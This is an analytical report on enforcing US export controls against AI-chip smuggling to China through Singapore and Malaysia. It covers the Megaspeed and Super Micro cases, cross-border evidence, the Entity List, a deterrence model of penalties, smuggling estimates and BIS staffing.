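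Charging intermediaries with defrauding the supplier might also work in Singapore, where lying to a supplier about the end user can be fraud. The 1931 extradition treaty also lists obtaining goods by false pretences. The Super Micro indictment instead accuses the defendants of conspiring to defraud the US government. If US prosecutors ever seek extradition from Singapore, a charge of defrauding the supplier would probably be easier to match with local law than a charge of exporting without a BIS licence.

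### When local law allows it

Speedmatrix brought its own servers and chips into Malaysia, and such imports need no permit, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Malaysian data centres also don't have to disclose their end users (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A company could therefore import a thousand servers and rent them to customers in Shenzhen without breaking Malaysia's import or disclosure rules. Malaysia and Singapore both say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though they expect companies to take those controls into account.

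Chinese customers are also common in Malaysian data centres. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Nvidia lets its cloud partners there do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers. The presence of a Chinese customer is therefore not a sign of a crime under Malaysian law.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for AI chips that leave the country. Malaysian prosecutors might have no offence to charge if someone sent servers to China before then with truthful papers. For later shipments without a permit, prosecutors could use the Strategic Trade Act, and an American extradition request would be more likely to meet the dual-criminality test.

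### Evidence in another country

Companies bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore police investigated whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. The declarations were in Singapore, but the records that could prove them false were in the countries the servers came from and went to.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Super Micro gave Singapore's police limited cooperation. At a meeting on 7 July 2025, police and prosecutors asked American officials for help. From September the police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times, but by November 2026 they had received little help.

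In February 2026, Singapore decided it could not prove that Huang Le had committed an offence over the declarations. On 19 March, three weeks after she left, American prosecutors unsealed the first Super Micro indictment. They have since described a message in which Liaw allegedly named Megaspeed as the real buyer of more than 1,000 servers. This is the kind of evidence Singapore was looking for, but it is unclear when prosecutors obtained the message or whether it implicates Huang Le.

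US authorities may have had a legal reason to withhold material, because US law keeps grand jury evidence secret and prosecutors normally need a court order to give it to a foreign government. They may also have feared that a suspect would hear of the case before being arrested. Singapore's account may be incomplete, since it has an interest in blaming others for an investigation in which a suspect went free.

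### Permission to visit

The BIS check on 24 June 2025 was voluntary, so Megaspeed could have refused it. American investigators had been looking at the company since 2024, but Singapore says it learned of their interest only through the check. The two countries therefore investigated the same company separately for about four months.

CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the check took place in Singapore. The servers that police were tracing, however, had gone to Malaysia. Officers in Singapore could question managers and read contracts, but to count the servers they would have needed access to data centres in Malaysia, with the consent of the Malaysian government and probably of the landlords.

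Visits by local officials can also be mistaken for official clearance. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres, and any visits there were routine monitoring of the industry. MITI also warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. A seller told that officials have visited a customer should therefore ask what they inspected.

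### China's blocking measures

A 2018 law bars people and companies in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without the government's approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar rule for data stored in China. If American prosecutors asked one of Megaspeed's Chinese customers for its contracts, the customer could break Chinese law by sending them.

Blocking measures forbid companies from obeying a foreign law. Under rules from January 2021, China's commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with a foreign measure that unjustifiably restricts their business with third countries. Renting chips in Malaysia could count as such business. A company that loses money because another company obeyed the measure can sue that company for compensation.

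Beijing's recent instruction to ignore US sanctions responded to American action against small independent oil refineries, not chip controls, according to Kharon. The instruction may still make Chinese distributors more reluctant to name their customers, though the export-control lawyer Fisher-Owens thinks some will cooperate to please their American and European suppliers.

Before a sale, the supplier can refuse to deliver until the buyer answers its questions. After the sale, the Chinese company already has its chips and has less reason to risk trouble at home by answering. Blocking measures therefore hinder investigations more than they help buyers get chips from careful sellers.

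### What the Entity List can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company on the Entity List without a defendant, a trial or a foreign government's consent. It must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote.

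Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the November listing covers three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not find that they had diverted anything, so the listing is not evidence of diversion for a criminal court.

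Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses applications by default. The restriction covers ordinary spare parts as well as chips, so the companies will find it harder to repair the servers they have. Foreign suppliers also have to comply if they want to keep their own access to American goods.

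The listing does not take away Megaspeed's servers or stop the company from renting them out. It also does not clearly stop Megaspeed from renting computing power from someone else, because BIS has traditionally not treated renting as an export. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying the company.

### How a new company escapes

A listing applies to a named company, so the company's owners can start again under a new name. The Advanced Engineering Research Organization, a Pakistani company that buys for the country's missile and drone programmes, has been on the list since 2014. Ten years later, BIS was still adding companies that it said had acted as fronts or buying agents for the organization, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

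The Bureau of Industry and Security can make the Entity List harder to evade by including aliases and addresses. Its listing for Megaspeed included the alias "7Road International", and its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covered three addresses as well as 26 organisations. But officials have to keep adding names. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that they added none from October 2025 until at least June 2026. It argues that a list that stops growing loses its value because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries.

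The Affiliates Rule would automatically cover companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. It adds the listed owners' stakes together and counts indirect ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If two listed companies owned 30% and 20% of a server dealer, exports to the dealer would need a licence, although neither company would control it alone. If the dealer owned half of another company, exports to that company would need one too, although the listed companies' combined stake in it would be only 25%.

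The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce with China. Beijing matched it by suspending its own export controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The rule's return may therefore depend more on the trade talks than on the amount of smuggling.

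In the meantime, BIS has to list each subsidiary by name, as it did with Speedmatrix. If Megaspeed owned an unlisted subsidiary in the Philippines, the Entity List would not restrict that subsidiary's own purchases, but a seller that knew the goods were for Megaspeed would still need a licence.

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not stop the simplest way around it, which is for the owners of a listed company to set up a second company in their own names. The rule counts shares held by the listed company, not shares held by its owners, so the new company would be free to buy until BIS listed it or its owners.

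### What cooperation has produced

The three governments' joint work has produced few results so far. The United States and Singapore carried out the June 2025 check and interviewed Huang Le. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November 2026, and that both sides agreed to keep discussing the case. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the US listing that his country would continue investigating.

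Malaysia joined the inquiries late. On 10 November, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Three days later, his ministry, MITI, said that it was working with customs to find out whether the companies' chips had left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had sent chips out of Malaysia and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request, but he promised to cooperate.

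Singapore's ministry, however, says it asked destination countries for information, and the servers went to Malaysia. Both accounts can be true if Singapore's police asked their Malaysian colleagues informally. If so, the request apparently did not lead to a Malaysian investigation, although American investigators had been interested in the company for two years.

Nvidia's refusal to sell was the quickest result, coming within weeks of Commerce's request for records, and it needed no treaty. But it stopped only sales that Nvidia could connect with Megaspeed. In July 2025, Liaw allegedly asked Shao to order another 256 servers, though it is unclear whether any were for Megaspeed.

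### Licences for whole countries

The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies regardless of a company's name. If someone replaced Megaspeed with a new Malaysian company, its supplier would need a licence before delivering any AI servers, and BIS could check the new company's premises and owners first. The end user's name would also appear in an application to the US government, so giving a false name would be easier to punish than lying only to a distributor.

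The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. This gives Malaysia and Singapore a stronger reason to investigate companies that have broken no obvious local law.

The objection to the licence requirement is that it burdens honest buyers because of the acts of a few. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and Johari plans to inform all of them once Washington officially communicates the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Even if ten were fronts, most of the other 107 that lack an American parent would still need a licence for their chips.

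Waiting for a licence can be expensive. If an operator had ordered 1,000 servers with eight chips each and could rent out every chip for $2 an hour, it would lose $384,000 of revenue a day, or about $35 million if the licence took 90 days. Uncertainty was already disrupting financing before BIS released the rule. On 13 November, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped and that delays of up to six months were likely.

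The licensing burden is harder to justify because the rule's main exemption depends on having an American parent company, not on how risky the buyer is. A Malaysian university that has kept its servers in the same room for years needs a licence for new ones, while ALX Solutions in California and Hao Global in Texas were American companies, and Hao Global has pleaded guilty to smuggling. BIS could instead exempt buyers that pass surprise audits or whose chips pass location checks, wherever their parent companies are based.

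A licence requirement also helps only if someone checks the applications. BIS's only officer in Southeast Asia in 2025 would have needed more than a year to visit each of Malaysia's 117 projects once, even at two visits a week. Without more staff, BIS would have to approve many licences without verifying the applicant's statements, which a front company can easily falsify.

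## Whether the penalties deter

In the economist Gary Becker's model, from *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), a person commits a crime when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A front company therefore has a reason to give BIS false answers if it expects to earn more from the chips than this expected loss.

### When smuggling pays

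Suppose a smuggler buys servers for a price V and can resell them in China at a profit of 30%. If officers seize the shipment on the way, the smuggler loses the goods and nothing else. If p is the chance of a seizure, the smuggler breaks even when:

(1 − p) × 0.3V = p × V

This gives p = 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%. A smuggler who cares only about money will give up if the chance of losing a shipment is higher than that.

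If BIS also collects a fine of 2V, the usual civil maximum for one violation, the loss rises to 3V and the break-even point falls to 0.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 9%.

A smuggler who would gain $3.66 million from a $12.2 million shipment, with a 15% chance of detection, has an expected gain of about $3.1 million. If the smuggler can lose only the goods, the expected loss is $1.8 million, so the shipment is worth the risk. The fine raises the expected loss to $5.5 million, which is more than the expected gain.

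The table gives the break-even chance of detection for other profits.

| Profit | Goods lost, no fine collected | Goods lost, a tenth of the 2V fine collected | Goods lost, whole 2V fine collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 29% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 45% | 25% |

Real profits may be well above 30%. In the Keelung case, prosecutors estimate that reselling 74 servers made more than $21.2 million in profit, or roughly $286,000 per server, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026). If each server cost $500,000, a hypothetical price, the profit would be 57%, and the resellers would break even with a 36% chance of losing the goods. Markups vary widely among the deals in Epoch AI's collection of press reports. One broker reportedly handled $180 million of servers that sold for about $230 million, a markup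 of 28%, while another order sold for about twice its original price. Several intermediaries may have shared these markups.

Taiwanese officials also stopped 56 of the Keelung group's servers. If the group paid more than about $379,000 for each and never gets them back, it lost more on those 56 than it made on the other 74. A single interception can therefore turn a profitable scheme into a losing one, although the people who bear the loss may not be the ones who made the profit.

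Enforcement can also make smuggling more profitable. If officers seize more chips, those that reach China become scarcer and sell for more, which makes the next shipment more tempting. Legal sales would lower prices and weaken that incentive, but in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

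### Fines that nobody can collect

Becker pointed out that a government can save money by raising fines and spending less on catching people. That works only if offenders can pay. Economists call a defendant without enough assets "judgment-proof", and a shell company that passes on its money within days is a good example. If BIS can expect to collect only a tenth of the 2V fine, the break-even chance of being caught at a 30% profit is 20%, only slightly lower than with no fine.

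The timing of discovery also matters. If the authorities discover a shipment after the chips have reached China, they can no longer seize the chips, and the smuggler has already been able to sell them. A court can order the smuggler to forfeit the proceeds, which would hurt as much as losing the chips in transit, but only if the money can be recovered. Prosecutors say the profit in the Keelung case went to a fugitive.

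The p in Becker's test is therefore the chance that the smuggler suffers the loss, which can be much smaller than the chance of discovery. Suppose the authorities eventually learn of 25% of shipments but seize the goods or collect the fine in only a fifth of those cases. The smuggler then faces a 5% risk, which is too low to deter even if the loss is the goods plus the whole fine.

### What prison adds

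A prison sentence applies regardless of the offender's wealth, and a company cannot serve it for its employees. It should most deter people who earn little from a scheme and have a career to lose. Prosecutors in the Keelung case allege that some Super Micro staff received bonuses worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to EconoTimes. Suppose an employee who earns $100,000 a year would gain $50,000 by approving a false end user, and would spend three years in prison if convicted. That employee would lose $300,000 in pay. If the $50,000 were also forfeited, the expected loss would exceed the expected gain once the chance of conviction passed about 14%. The threshold is far lower for anyone who also counts the loss of freedom.

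The threat of prison does little to deter an organiser who can stay in China. But organisers need help from people in places where police can arrest them, such as a sales manager at the manufacturer or a broker in California. Someone inside the manufacturer who can get an order past the compliance team is harder to replace than a broker, so the threat of prison probably does the most good when it deters insiders.

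The simple model leaves out how people judge risk. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much stronger evidence that certain punishment deters than that severe punishment does. Most of the studies it covers concern ordinary crime, and a trading company may weigh risks more carefully than a burglar does. But both can easily ignore a penalty that comes years after the profit.

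### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, front companies set themselves up as real cloud providers, buy in bulk and send part of their stock to China. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of orders on reported cases where it could, then ran the model many times with different values.

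CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Later estimates use H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, so the more powerful B200 counts as more than one.

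| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from cases and resellers | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from trade records | 2024 and 2025 | Over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | — |

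The newsletter ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it listed alleged diversions, allowed for claims that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled up the rest to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use such sellers. This gave about 700,000.

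The three medians are similar partly because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's model of the resale market both built on CNAS's work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be.

Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis that compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be some 94,000 chips. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because customs services often record imports by country of origin. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore count as Malaysian in China's figures but not as an export to China in Malaysia's. But the comparison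 misses any chips that took another route.

Even the lower estimates would matter to China's AI industry. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's available computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 24% of that.

### Why seizures don't give a detection rate

Officers seized 102 servers in the two announced Malaysian cases of 2026 and stopped 56 in Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, that is about 1,260 chips, less than half a percent of the 280,000 that Epoch AI's model gives as its median estimate of chips smuggled to China in 2025. This suggests that seizures are rare, but the comparison mixes two years and leaves out unannounced seizures. The 280,000 also covers only chips that reached China, while a true seizure rate would divide seized chips by all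 the chips that smugglers tried to move.

Allegations cover far more chips. Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of its median estimate. Almost nine-tenths of these come from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases.

The list includes chips that journalists reported missing, and no court has ruled on most of the allegations, so it doesn't show that the authorities detect 43% of smuggling. For Super Micro, the list counts the full $2.5 billion of orders, not just the $510 million of diversions that prosecutors specified. For Megaspeed, it counts the 50,000 chips that the company reportedly imported but Nvidia did not find in its data centres. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

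The calculation would also be circular, because Epoch AI's total rests partly on an assumed detection rate of about 25%. Dividing the known cases by that total mostly gives back that assumed rate. The percentage will also change when prosecutors reveal older cases. Greg Lui's arrest in October 2026, for instance, came after Epoch AI published its list.

The estimates also cannot show whether penalties have worked so far. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but the United States also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, for part of 2025. That gave buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. The increase might have been larger without the prosecutions.

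### BIS's budget and caseload

Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 financial year, according to the House Appropriations Committee. About half goes to enforcement. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), testimony by the head of the agency, lists $122 million and 299 positions for the enforcement unit, with 25 officials stationed abroad. Not all 299 are agents, and they cover every kind of controlled product. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported chip deals, more than the enforcement unit's budget.

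In February 2026 BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, told a House subcommittee that "our resources are spread thin". In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) also said that violators exploit the unit's small staff by diverting more goods. In July Kessler said his officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and more than their counterparts at similar agencies have. Neither said how many cases were open, so outsiders cannot work out how many each agent has.

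| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The request includes 290 more agents, 57 people to find leads and help prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who could also testify as technical witnesses, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full $450 million.

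Congress has not passed that bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) holds agencies to 2026 spending rates until 11 December. Smith (2026) reports in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that House appropriators introduced another stopgap on 8 December, which would run until 19 March 2027. BIS cannot get the money for the new agents before spring unless Congress makes an exception for it.

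BIS also has to keep its existing staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and plans its staffing one year at a time. According to GAO, BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024.

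### The case for more agents

More agents could follow up more leads, which would raise the chance of detection. They could also trace money and find witnesses, which would help penalize the smugglers they detect. There seem to be leads to follow. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. BIS analysts could do the same and then use legal powers that a research group lacks.

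Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* cites Lutnick's claim that the agents bring in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines. The lower figure fits the 2025 financial year, when the enforcement unit received $87 million and, according to Peters, generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. But $95 million of that came from one case, against Cadence, and the next 290 agents may not find another case that large. Agents who pursue shell companies in Asia will probably collect much less, even if they do more to stop smuggling.

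More staff will also achieve little if their superiors don't let them work. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) cites a CBS News report that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025. A former official said investigators "were not empowered to pursue the enforcement of the law to its fullest extent". An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), cites former officials who describe "chaos" and micromanagement. These are allegations, and Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. If they are true, the size of the budget does not explain the whole backlog.

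### The case for harsher penalties

Peters wants heavier fines as well as more staff, because he considers the current fines too low to deter. He compares the fixed maximum of about $374,000 with roughly $1.2 million under the law on arms exports. The comparison matters little for AI servers, because the fine can instead reach twice the value of the transaction, which exceeds $1.2 million for a sale of just three servers.

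The proposal to raise the multiple from two to four would make a real difference to companies that can pay. At a 30% profit, it would lower the break-even point from 9% to about 6%. If BIS could collect only a tenth of the fine, the break-even point would fall only from 20% to 18%. The change would not affect a shell company with no money.

Large manufacturers are the best targets for such fines. According to Kharon, Applied Materials feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion of business a year at risk, four times the fine it later paid. Fisher-Owens, the export-control lawyer, thinks BIS set that fine at the maximum partly because big companies take little notice of small fines. A higher maximum could therefore persuade a manufacturer to question its distributors more closely, even if it did not deter the distributors.

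Penalties cannot deter people who don't know they are breaking the law, and Coastal, the brush maker, apparently didn't know. Guidance would have helped more there than a larger fine. *More Guards, No Guides* criticises BIS for seeking money for agents without offering exporters more support.

### The case for technical tracking

Location verification could raise the chance of detection more than either measure, because software can query every chip every day while an official can visit only one building at a time. CNAS recommends it for this reason and because it would give the government much better data on how many chips go missing.

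Missing chips are hard to recover, so the main benefit of detecting a diversion would be to stop the next order. If a front company keeps buying until it is caught, an average of 19 shipments get through when each has a 5% chance of detection, compared with one when the chance is 50%. At the higher rate, the owners would have to create new companies much more often and persuade a manufacturer to trust each one. Detection has to be quick, though, since $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

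Tracking also creates work. If 1% of a million chips failed to respond, officials would have to explain 10,000 alerts, most of which would probably have innocent causes. Somebody would have to call the owners and visit the sites.

BIS should hire more agents first, because it needs them for the cases it already has and would need them to act on tracking data. Raising the maximum fine would cost almost nothing, so Congress has little reason to wait, but a higher maximum would mainly affect companies that BIS can already collect fines from.
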